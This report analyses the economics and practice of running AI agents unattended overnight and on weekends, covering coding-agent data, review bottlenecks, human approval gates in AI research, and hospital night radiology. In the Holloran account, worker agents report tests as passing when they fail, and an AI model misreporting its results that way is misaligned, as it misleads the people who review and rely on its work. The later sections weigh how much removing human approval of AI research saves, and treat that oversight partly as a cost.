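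Resuming an agent after an overnight pause costs little more than resuming it after a long coffee break. In the Copilot data, the server could usually reuse at least 95% of the conversation after a pause of less than two minutes. The median fell to about 70% after 2 to 10 minutes, and to 5% or less after more than 10 minutes. By then the server usually has to reprocess almost the whole conversation, so another 15 hours add little to the bill. This cost depends more on the number of pauses than on their length. A user who checks on an agent every 15 minutes may pay for reprocessing dozens of times a day, while a user who leaves it alone all night pays at most once, unless the agent's own tools run for a long time.

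Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both suggest that software can keep a cache alive by sending a small request just before it expires. At the prices above, each refresh of the 166,721-token conversation costs 8 cents, while reprocessing it costs $1.04. Refreshing every five minutes is cheaper for pauses of up to about an hour, but would cost about $16 over a 16-hour night.

Providers could instead keep every cache for longer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that extending the limit from five minutes to an hour would raise the share of text that servers can reuse from about 94% to 98.6%. But it would take about 2.7 times as much memory for the paused sessions. The agent's workspace, with its files and running programs, also has to remain available. Chang and colleagues tested moving workspaces out of memory while the agent waited for its model. Average memory use fell by a factor of 4.6,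 with less than 0.5% added delay. They did not test this on pauses for people, which are longer and should leave more time to move workspaces.

### Running several agents at once

Users can make up for the time an agent spends waiting by running other agents. If each session is active 20% of the time, five sessions do as much work as one agent that never stops, and the user turns to each session as it finishes.

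METR measured how many agents its own staff run at once, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical employees in January 2026. The heaviest user averaged 2.32 main agents during active periods. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, so most of the time they had only one running.

The heaviest user often had ten or more terminal windows open. With ten sessions open and 2.32 agents working, each would be active about 23% of the time, close to the 20% in Chang and colleagues' median session. The match may be a coincidence, because ten is only a rough count of the user's open windows. But someone who seems to be running a large team of agents can still be keeping only two or three busy.

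The heaviest user saved the most time. METR had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, then divided the estimate by the time the employee spent. The ratio was 11.6 for the heaviest user and between 2.1 and 6.3 for the others. Working in parallel raises this ratio directly, because a ten-minute period counts only once even if the person uses several agents in it.

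METR treats these figures as rough upper limits on the productivity gain. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of people's own, and usually too high. People also use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and the extra tasks they run in parallel may be the least valuable. With only seven people, the study cannot show that running more agents caused the difference. The heaviest user also worked with Claude Code for 11.3 hours on an average active day, far longer than anyone else.

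The same person wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, which sometimes let an agent run for one to three hours or more. Such runs are much longer than an ordinary turn and could also be useful after work. The heaviest user's day, with 2.32 agents running for 11.3 hours, comes to about 26 agent-hours. Ten three-hour runs started just before the person went home would add 30 agent-hours, more than doubling the total, even though every agent would be idle again by late evening. But the person would need ten tasks clear enough for agents to do without asking questions, and would have ten results to check in the morning.

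## Code written overnight and reviewed in the morning

Some developers already run coding agents overnight and check the results the next day. Two have described in detail how a task on a list becomes a change that can be merged. One had 36 changes to review after a single session, and the other received a report of work that had not been done.

### Holloran's five daily sessions

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an unattended Claude Code system that works on eight of the developer's own repositories, including a blog, a few small sites and three web apps with databases. A small computer starts a session at 1:05, 6:05, 11:05, 16:05 and 21:05 every day. For someone who works from 9 to 5 on weekdays, 25 of the week's 35 sessions start outside working hours. Running on nights and weekends therefore allows 3.5 times as many sessions as running only during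 working hours, as long as there is enough work for all of them.

The work starts with an issue, a written description of a bug or a feature, which Holloran may file the night before. At the start of each session, a coordinating agent sorts the tasks. It puts any repository whose main version is failing its tests first, followed by open pull requests with failing tests, Holloran's review comments, and open issues in order of priority. Last, the agent turns follow-up ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

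Each task goes to a separate worker agent, which gets a short brief and a fresh copy of the code. The worker writes the change, runs the repository's checks and sends the changed lines to a second model for review. The second model never sees the worker's reasoning, because in Holloran's experience a model that reviews its own work in the same conversation mostly agrees with itself. The worker keeps making fixes until the reviewer finds no more problems, then opens a pull request.

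The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but cannot approve or merge them. Holloran gets a review request only after every automated test has passed. Each pull request lists the checks, the number of review rounds and the findings that the worker chose to skip. Holloran reads the skipped findings first. When a task needs a decision, the coordinating agent writes the question in a shared file instead of guessing, so the other tasks can continue while that one waits for an answer.

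Agents can also revise code overnight. If Holloran comments on a pull request at 17:00, any of the three sessions that start before 9:00 the next morning can deliver a corrected version. The feedback round then takes no time out of the working day.

In one session in November 2026, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. This was probably one of the better sessions, and Holloran doesn't give a total for the five months or the time spent on reviews. If "a few hours" means four, and Holloran did nothing else, the 36 reviews took less than seven minutes each on average. At the 0.8 hours each used in the earlier example of a review team, they would have taken about 29 hours. Someone who owns all eight repositories and needs nobody else's approval can work at that speed, but a company with paying customers might not want to.

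Worker agents reported that tests had passed when the same tests failed in GitHub's own run. Logins failed without any error message, and access tokens leaked into the session records. Making some repositories private used up a month's allowance of testing time in 11 days. After each instructive failure, the coordinating agent wrote a note for later sessions. There are now 98 notes, some of which correct earlier ones.

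### Yuvanelis's twelve empty sessions

*While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a similar job with a time slot from 2:00 to 5:00. One night, two projects had tasks waiting, but no coding assistant started because the program that runs it had moved to a different location on the computer the day before.

The job checked only once a minute whether an assistant was still running, so it recorded each failed start as a one-minute session. Because nothing marked the tasks as attempted, the job kept retrying both projects until it reached its limit of twelve sessions. It stopped after 726 seconds, 720 of them spent waiting, and left two hours and 48 minutes of its slot unused.

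The morning report was headlined "A quiet night". Yuvanelis read in the twelve lines below that finished work was waiting on the computer because the automatic upload had failed, but there was no finished work.

A faulty comparison had produced the twelve lines. The job checked whether an assistant had saved anything new by comparing the latest version on the assistant's branch with the version on the server. A new branch has no version on the server, so the lookup failed and the job used the word "none" instead. Because "none" never matches a real version, the job treated every new branch as having unsent work. Twelve real coding sessions had received the same message two nights earlier, and Yuvanelis had not noticed anything wrong.

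The repaired job records the version before an assistant starts and checks it afterwards. If nothing has changed and the session lasted less than 30 seconds, the job reports a failed start. An assistant wrote this repair the following night. One night later, the job opened its first two merge requests (pull requests), five days after Yuvanelis had rebuilt it for that purpose. Yuvanelis does not mention whether they were accepted or how long the diagnosis took.

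A developer at the keyboard would have noticed within seconds that the program was missing. Yuvanelis advises testing an overnight report by doing something that night that should change the report, such as trying to start a command that doesn't exist.

### What people leave for the night

According to an essay on tianpan.co, overnight work is usually limited to changes that are mechanical, well tested and easy to undo. Changes to logins, payments, data models or public interfaces wait until people are working. Good tests can show the agent that a change is wrong when no person is there to check it, and if the tests miss something, the change is easy to reverse.

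Companies set similar limits on unattended work at any hour. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a system at Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, that turns small, low-risk tasks into draft pull requests. The system limits how often an agent may retry and what it may touch, and a person must approve each change before it is merged.

Unattended agents also suit work that nobody is waiting for. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed engineers, and about a quarter of the answers described tasks that people would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. One was a programming problem that the team would never have started because it would have taken weeks. The survey did not ask about night work, but if agents mostly do such tasks at night, the team finishes more work without getting what it needs most any sooner.

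Some tasks will turn out to be ambiguous at 2:00 a.m., however well people choose them. The tianpan.co essay recommends that the agent write the question down, as Holloran's agents do, then follow the most cautious interpretation and finish whatever it can. A person can answer a list of ten questions in perhaps fifteen minutes in the morning.

### Weekend and night activity

Two developers' accounts cannot show how common this is. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counts the pull requests on public GitHub that carry a coding agent's mark. The table gives its daily averages from 11 May to 26 August 2026.

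| Agent | Weekend difference | Pull requests per weekend day | Per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent | −22.7% | 2,331 | 3,017 |
| Devin | −17.1% | 1,041 | 1,256 |
| Cursor's agents | −14.9% | 6,205 | 7,294 |
| Codex | −10.7% | 20,656 | 23,142 |
| Claude Code | −10.5% | 63,600 | 71,034 |
| Jules | −1.3% | 5,924 | 6,002 |

Amplifying interprets the size of the weekend drop as a sign of who uses each agent. Companies mostly work on weekdays, while people often work on personal projects at weekends. That would explain why the drop is so much larger for Copilot than for Jules, Google's coding agent. It also means that a small drop doesn't prove agents are working unattended, because a hobbyist who approves every step on a Saturday adds just as much to the weekend count as an agent running alone.

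Other periods give different results, mainly for Claude Code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a June snapshot, found that Claude Code produced 14.4% fewer pull requests per day at weekends than on weekdays, Copilot 23.4% fewer and Jules 0.2% more. When Amplifying extended the period in the table to 31 October, Copilot's weekend drop was 22% and Jules's was 2.1%, but Claude Code produced 0.9% more per day at weekends. If both the table and the extended version are right, Claude Code must have produced about 9% more pull requests per weekend day than per weekday between 27 August and 31 October.

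That would be a remarkable change in how people use it, but measurement error is at least as likely. Amplifying counts Copilot, Jules and Devin exactly, but for Claude Code it relies on a credit line that the agent adds and users can switch off. It warns that large estimates of this kind can vary by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next.

Amplifying's figures are daily, so they don't show what time of day the work was done. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) also gives no hourly breakdown of its 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, nearly all of them Copilot's, but it does report what started each session. About four-fifths began after somebody commented on a pull request, reviewed one, assigned an issue or typed a prompt. About 2% began automatically after a failed test run or similar workflow, or after an alert about security, quality or test coverage. Scheduled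 runs were so rare that they were counted in a leftover category, which made up 0.1% of sessions.

So most of these sessions probably began while a developer was awake and working, whatever the hour. The data don't include agents that people run on their own computers, as Holloran does, and scheduled night work may be more common among those agents.

Commits that involve AI-written code seem to fall outside working hours only slightly more often than other commits, if at all. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports shares of 37.2% and 35.8% respectively, and no consistent difference at weekends.

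Even a clear rise in activity at night could come from people working late. At the company He and colleagues studied, activity outside working hours grew from 7% to 11% of the total as developers adopted AI tools. A 2025 report by the software analytics company Multitudes, described in Scientific American, found that out-of-hours commits rose 19.6% among more than 500 developers. Their merged pull requests rose 27.2%, so the share of work they did out of hours may not have grown.

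### Codex tasks worth eight hours of human work

An agent can work all night only if somebody gives it enough to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use OpenAI's Codex and found that their requests are quickly getting larger. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours, and by May 2026 the share was 25.6%.

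These figures count users, not requests, so someone who tried one large task in May counts as much as someone who set one every evening. A language model estimated the times from the conversations of a 0.1% sample of users. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat the thresholds as directional, not exact.

As with METR's estimate of task length, the eight hours are a person's time without AI, not the agent's running time. An agent that works ten times as fast finishes in 48 minutes, so if it starts at 17:00, it is idle before 18:00. To fill a 16-hour weeknight, it would need 20 such tasks in a row, or a single task that would take a person 160 hours. Conversely, slow tests can keep an agent running for hours on a change that a person could write in minutes.

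The research group Epoch AI used AI models to estimate the human time behind 7,524 merged pull requests in Codex's public repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours. One agent working at human speed could not do that much in a day, so either the agents work faster than people, several run at once, or some of the work began on earlier days.

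Large requests also tend to come at the beginning of a conversation. In Johnston and colleagues' data, the first message was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. After the first result, people mostly asked for narrower changes. An agent can do the large first task overnight, but it can't make the later changes until somebody has looked at the result.

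Running times at OpenAI confirm that agents are mostly idle at night, even where employees face no limits on use. On 11 June 2026 the median employee who used Codex had it running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, adding together the hours of agents that ran at the same time. Three agents running around the clock would reach about that total, as would nine agents running through an eight-hour workday. The measure leaves out scripted runs, so it might not include a scheduled system like Holloran's.

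### Reverts, rework and review rounds

In *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, Gupta (2026) asked whether code written entirely by agents is any good. Gupta co-founded Greptile, which sells automated code review and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The data come from pull requests that Greptile reviewed for its customers. The share of merged pull requests that showed signs of full AI authorship rose from 0.86% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026.

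Gupta identified code written by agents by looking for a bot listed as the author, a line crediting the agent, or the branch names that Codex and Cursor create. Despite the title, these markers don't show whether the code was written at night. A pull request that Claude Code opens after a developer has watched it work all morning has the same markers as one it opens while the developer is asleep.

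| Author | Reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests | Reworked by someone else within 7 days | Average review rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.19 | 5.7% | 2.46 |
| Claude | 1.80 | 8.1% | 2.19 |
| People | 2.72 | 10.0% | 2.21 |
| Cursor's background agents | 3.41 | 8.8% | 2.46 |
| Devin | 3.50 | 13.5% | 2.11 |

A revert undoes a merged change. Codex and Claude had clearly lower revert rates than humans. Codex had about 31 reverts, compared with the 71 expected at the human rate. Cursor and Devin had higher rates than humans, but those differences are less certain. Cursor had about 25 reverts, compared with an expected 20, which could easily be chance.

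People might give agents the easy work. Gupta tested this with developers who had opened at least three agent-written and three human-written pull requests, and found that the agent-written ones were about 20% larger. But a large change can still be safe, and Gupta suspects that people keep the risky changes for themselves. Much of the "human" code probably also came from AI tools, since nearly every developer now has one open.

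The rework measure can miss repairs to code that agents write overnight. It counts a pull request as reworked only if a different author changes one of its files within a week, because Gupta treats a developer's own follow-ups as normal progress. If an agent writes code under a developer's account on Monday night and the developer spends Tuesday repairing it, the repair does not count.

A week may also be too short. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* follows commits for 90 days. Commits with AI-written code were slightly more likely to need later fixes, and their code took longer to stabilize, though a small group of commits seems to account for most of the effect.

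*Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) found that developers replaced lines committed between 22:00 and 5:00 at a rate about 16% higher than other lines. Weekend commits lasted as long as weekday ones in the main analysis. The study covers all commits, not just agents'. Its possible explanations for the faster replacement of night commits are urgent fixes, experimental features and misrecorded time zones, none of which would make an agent's work worse at night than at noon.

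Gupta's data also support the habit of keeping login code for the daytime. Per line, Greptile's reviewer flagged ways to bypass a login 1.5 times as often in Claude's code as in code written by people. It flagged missing checks on which customer may see which data 1.75 times as often. These counts are rough because they come from a keyword search of the review comments.

### Time to merge

In *Coding Agents*, Amplifying also reports on 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, all in public repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). No human reviewer had looked at 44.3% of them. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, so this share may include changes that a developer read and merged alone.

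The median time from opening to merging was 11 minutes for Codex, 17 for Devin, 25 for Claude Code and 43 for Copilot. It was 1.2 hours for Jules and 4.3 hours for Cursor.

A pull request that an agent opens at 2:00 and a person merges at 9:00 takes seven hours to merge. For each of these agents, at least half of the merged pull requests took less time than that, so either a person was available to merge them or the merge did not need one. Some finished work does wait for its owner to wake up, but this does not seem to be the usual pattern on public GitHub.

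### Review backlogs

Companies usually require someone to approve a code change, so review capacity limits how much overnight work they can use. The tianpan.co essay cites a telemetry study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%.

He and colleagues found the same pressure at one company. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Pull requests marked as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same authors' other changes of similar size.

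A review backlog may result from poor drafts as well as from too many of them. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a study in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard followed 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, the firms wrote about 30% more code but did not complete significantly more tasks. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. Stricter approval rules after outages could explain part of this. One junior engineer told the researchers that only one senior colleague could approve changes, and looked at them about once a week. An agent working every night on that project would mostly have lengthened the queue of changes awaiting approval.

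*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code reaches users by comparing more than 100,000 GitHub developers with similar ones a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases. Without the agents that work alone, the increase in commits was 140%, so those agents raised total commits by only about a sixth.

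Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage of production combines what AI produces with human effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start with equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity) and human effort stays fixed, multiplying the AI's part by *x* multiplies the output of that stage by

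(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Working nights and weekends could at most multiply the amount of code by 4.2, which would raise the stage's output by 25%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, so any substantial further gain requires more human effort or less need for it.

Some teams have found ways to need less human review. AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, reports that a team at A Place for Mom, a service that helps families find care for older relatives, merged 2,822 of its 3,478 pull requests over ten months with the help of a ten-stage automated review. The team's principal engineer warns that two days' work now takes about two hours, and that developers may know too little about the resulting code to fix it when it breaks at night. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes using Claude Code and Codex to sort incoming pull requests before reading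 them. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026).

The limit may affect small teams less. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes teams that kept one person in charge of review throughout, even with dozens of agent pull requests. Few projects have produced enough agent pull requests to show at what point that arrangement stops working.

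The tianpan.co essay suggests matching the amount of night work to what reviewers can handle the next day, and gives two hours of sorting and checking as an example. In that time, a reviewer who spends seven minutes on each change, which is probably close to Holloran's pace, can review 17. A reviewer who spends 0.8 hours (48 minutes) on each can review only two or three, but a single agent that finishes a change every two hours produces eight in one weeknight.

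## Research inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to help build their next models. If those agents did research at all hours without waiting for people, new models might arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the time between an idea and its result is spent waiting for people who are away, and on whether the company has enough chips for the extra work.

### What already runs at night

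In a research cycle, somebody has an idea for improving a model, turns it into code, trains a model with the change, analyses the result and decides what to try next. Training already continues overnight because nobody needs to be present unless something breaks. Agents can write code and analyse results at any hour. They can also choose the next experiment, as autoresearch does every five minutes, but a bad choice wastes far more computing time when a run takes days on a large cluster.

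*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models handle the stages of research that follow the initial idea. Its eight tasks cover areas such as selecting training text and fine-tuning models. One agent, the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 GPU. The Researcher can watch the measurements during a run and cancel it. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first, so an agent may work for up to five days and nights without a person's approval.

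Agents are weaker at judging ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human research communities, more in turning directions into concrete approaches than in finding them. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so an agent with a good but unusual idea would score badly. Still, these results give a company some reason to keep people in charge of what its chips work on.

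### Three decisions and a 96-hour run

Suppose a training run takes 96 hours and only a person may make three decisions: whether to start, what to do about a problem partway through, and what to try next. If each question comes up at a random moment, it waits 15.2 hours on average for a team that works from 9 to 5 on weekdays. The cycle then takes

96 + 3 × 15.2 ≈ 142 hours

Removing the waits saves 46 hours, or about a third of the calendar time, and lets the company fit 1.5 times as many cycles into a year. The example leaves out time for coding, analysis and the decisions themselves. Those steps take time with or without gates, so including them would make the percentage saved smaller.

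The waits stay the same length however long the training takes, so they matter less for longer runs.

| Training time | Cycle with three waits | Calendar time saved by removing them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 54 hours | 85% |
| 24 hours | 70 hours | 66% |
| 96 hours | 142 hours | 32% |
| 2 weeks | 16 days | 12% |
| 90 days | 92 days | 2% |

Skipping human approval saves the largest share of time when agents run short experiments to test ideas one after another. A company that spends three months training a large model would hardly notice three waits for approval.

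Assuming that runs end at random times also overstates the loss when people know how long a run will take. Suppose a team starts a 96-hour run at 9:00 on a Monday and must make a decision after each run before starting the next. The first run ends at 9:00 on Friday and the second at 9:00 on Tuesday. The third ends at 9:00 on Saturday, so the next can't start until Monday, 48 hours later. The team completes three runs in two weeks, compared with 3.5 for an unattended agent, and loses only a seventh of the time to waiting. It could avoid that loss by saving a 144-hour run for the Tuesday start, because that run would end on Monday morning.

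### Idle chips

Waiting for human approval wastes chips only if no other job can use them. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, leaving 1,000 chips idle for the 46 hours of waiting costs the company about $114,000 per cycle.

If two projects share those chips, each with 96 hours of training and 46 hours of waiting per cycle, one can train while the other waits. The chips then stay busy nearly all the time, and the company completes a run about every 96 hours whether or not people have to approve anything. Both projects would occasionally wait at once, because the wait for an answer to any of the three questions can run into a weekend, but a third project could fill most of those gaps.

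Sharing a cluster among projects does more to maintain total output than to keep any one project on schedule. An urgent project would finish sooner with the chips to itself and no approval steps. The benefit of sharing also depends on the value of the other jobs. If a cluster spends Saturday on an experiment half as valuable as the one waiting for approval, the company loses half the value it could have gotten that day, even though every chip is busy.

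Agents also need chips to run, which limits how far a company can replace night work with more daytime agents. Matching one agent that works all week takes 4.2 agents working office hours, and they need 4.2 times as many chips while they run. Customers are also busiest during office hours, at least in the American Copilot data. A company with similar customers probably has spare chips at night, which research agents could use without taking capacity from anyone. Customers in other time zones would reduce that spare capacity.

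### Better experiments and more hours

*TasteVal* measures how efficiently a researcher uses experimental computing:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Both figures are for reaching the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

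At a ratio of 2.3, the model needs about 17.4 GPU hours to get as far as an expert does in 40. If the GPU ran only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., starting on Monday, the model would reach that point at about 10:25 a.m. on Wednesday. An expert whose experiments ran without a break would reach it at 1 a.m. on Wednesday. On this measure, choosing better experiments saves nearly as much calendar time as running them overnight.

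The two gains are separate because the GPU budget counts only the time when the chip is busy, so the multiplier excludes any benefit from an agent working while experts sleep. A lab that switched from daytime experts to unattended agents could in theory combine the gains, for a total of up to 2.3 × 4.2, or nearly ten times. But the multiplier comes from 40-hour attempts, and the autoresearch runs show how quickly returns can fall after that.

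The multiplier also applies only to serial work, where one chip runs one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round but does not increase the number of rounds.

The tasks are easier to leave to an agent than much of the work at an AI company, because each fits on one GPU and scoring a result typically takes under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see the scoring method, so the lower figures probably understate the models' abilities.

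Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it rarely abandoned an idea during a run unless the code had a bug. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. An agent that mistakes chance for progress at 20:00 can base the rest of the night's experiments on the mistake.

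Lack of originality is a less convincing reason to keep people on duty, at least for tasks like these. A reviewing model found no truly new structural component in 540 of the models' final submissions. It found none in the experts' submissions either, most of which combined known methods.

### Computing power as the limit

If a company's chips already run experiments day and night, agents working around the clock may only lengthen the queue of experiments. This is the main argument for the view that computing power, rather than labour, limits AI research. The counterargument is that better researchers get more out of each chip, so progress can speed up even if the number of chips stays fixed.

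Forecasters have built models around this disagreement. In 2025, Davidson and Eth of the research organisation Forethought examined whether AI could keep improving AI software at a growing pace with fixed hardware. In the AI Futures Model, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the speed of progress after AI has taken over all coding depends heavily on how fast its research taste (its ability to choose good problems and experiments) improves. In a 2026 economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI helps research by getting more work out of each unit of the computing that runs agents.

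As Jaffe and Sherburn describe them, neither the AI Futures Model nor the one by Cunningham and colleagues treats working hours as a separate input. An hour of computing is as productive at 3 a.m. as at noon, so a forecaster who counts a full year of computing implicitly assumes that agents work at night. Multiplying by a further 4.2 for round-the-clock work would count those hours twice. If agents had to wait for daytime approval and their chips sat idle in the meantime, such a forecast would overestimate the speed of progress.

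Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into both models. They measured general capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on that scale, compared with about 8 points in the AI Futures Model's existing settings. The faster rate moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raises the probability that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research arrive faster than the last, from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, which assume that skills *TasteVal* does not measure, such as choosing a problem, improve just as fast.

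In the economic model, progress sustains itself if each point of capability raises research effort by more than 0.154, in logarithmic units. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 0.09. Better taste adds a second effect, by raising the useful output of experimental computing:

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point

With both effects, progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. It does not sustain itself at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. In this calculation, human researchers slow progress by taking part of the budget, regardless of the hours they work.

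Evidence from Anthropic suggests that limits on computing power have not yet stopped AI research from accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026 and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

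The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The 80% also covers AI assistance of every kind, so it does not measure how much came from agents working while their users slept.

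Agents might ease a shortage of chips by thinking more while an experiment runs. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to produce 200,000 tokens before going idle between experiments, unless the current run ended first. It often predicted results and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. With the extra thinking, it was about 1.4 times as efficient with experimental computing, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. The method would suit the hours when a long run leaves an agent with nothing else to do.

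### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

A wait until Monday is short compared with delays Anthropic has chosen. The company postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and that wait could grow.

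The six-week training delay may have a smaller effect than the 14-day wait, according to the AI Futures Project's estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

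The training delay happens once, but the 14-day wait recurs with every new model, and each wait also delays the help that the model could have given with its successor. Approval gates recur too. In the 96-hour example, a company with three waits per cycle completes about 62 cycles a year, compared with 91 for a rival with none, so after a year it is nearly four months behind. Lifland also estimates that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, a delay of similar size. The four-month figure holds only if each cycle depends on the one before and nothing useful happens during the waits. Running two projects on the same chips would avoid most of the lost output.

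### Whether rivals would wait too

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and that progress "will still seem fast". In a follow-up essay, he argued that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, and accepts Amodei's point that the United States has other ways to slow China down. A delay of two or three days would be small compared with such a lead.

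A company acting alone must also consider its domestic competitors. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead wants legislation, which would also bind American competitors.

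Lifland doubts that national rules would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international agreement. If China refused, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

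The argument about rivals is weakest for approvals of large training runs. One average wait of 15.2 hours adds 0.7% to a 90-day run, so a company gains almost nothing by skipping approval. The pressure to skip it is greater for short experiments that depend on one another, where three waits can stretch eight hours of training to more than two days.

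## Reviewers on duty around the clock: hospital scans read at night

A company can keep requiring human approval and still avoid long waits by paying people to review at all hours. Hospitals have done this for decades. When a patient with a head injury arrives at 2 a.m., the emergency doctor needs a radiologist, a specialist in medical images, to interpret the scan. Hospitals cover the night with senior radiologists on shifts, trainees whose reports a senior checks in the morning, and radiologists in distant time zones. Researchers have measured how these arrangements affect waiting times and errors.

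### How remote reading works

A hospital that buys overnight readings sends its images over the internet to a radiologist in a city where it is daytime, such as Sydney or Bangalore. The radiologist returns a preliminary report, and the emergency doctor acts on it. *Globalization comes to radiology* (Brice, 2003) explains that a local radiologist reads the same images the next day and issues the final report, which also serves as a check on the first. *Emergency radiology coverage* reports an early feasibility test in which a radiologist in Bangalore, working from 8:00 to 16:00, read the scans of 102 emergency patients examined between 23:00 and 7:00.

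This avoids most of the trouble that follow-the-sun software teams had with handoffs. The remote radiologist gets a complete set of images and a fairly narrow question, and does not have to continue someone else's unfinished work. Approving an agent's action can be just as self-contained if the request includes what the reviewer needs to know.

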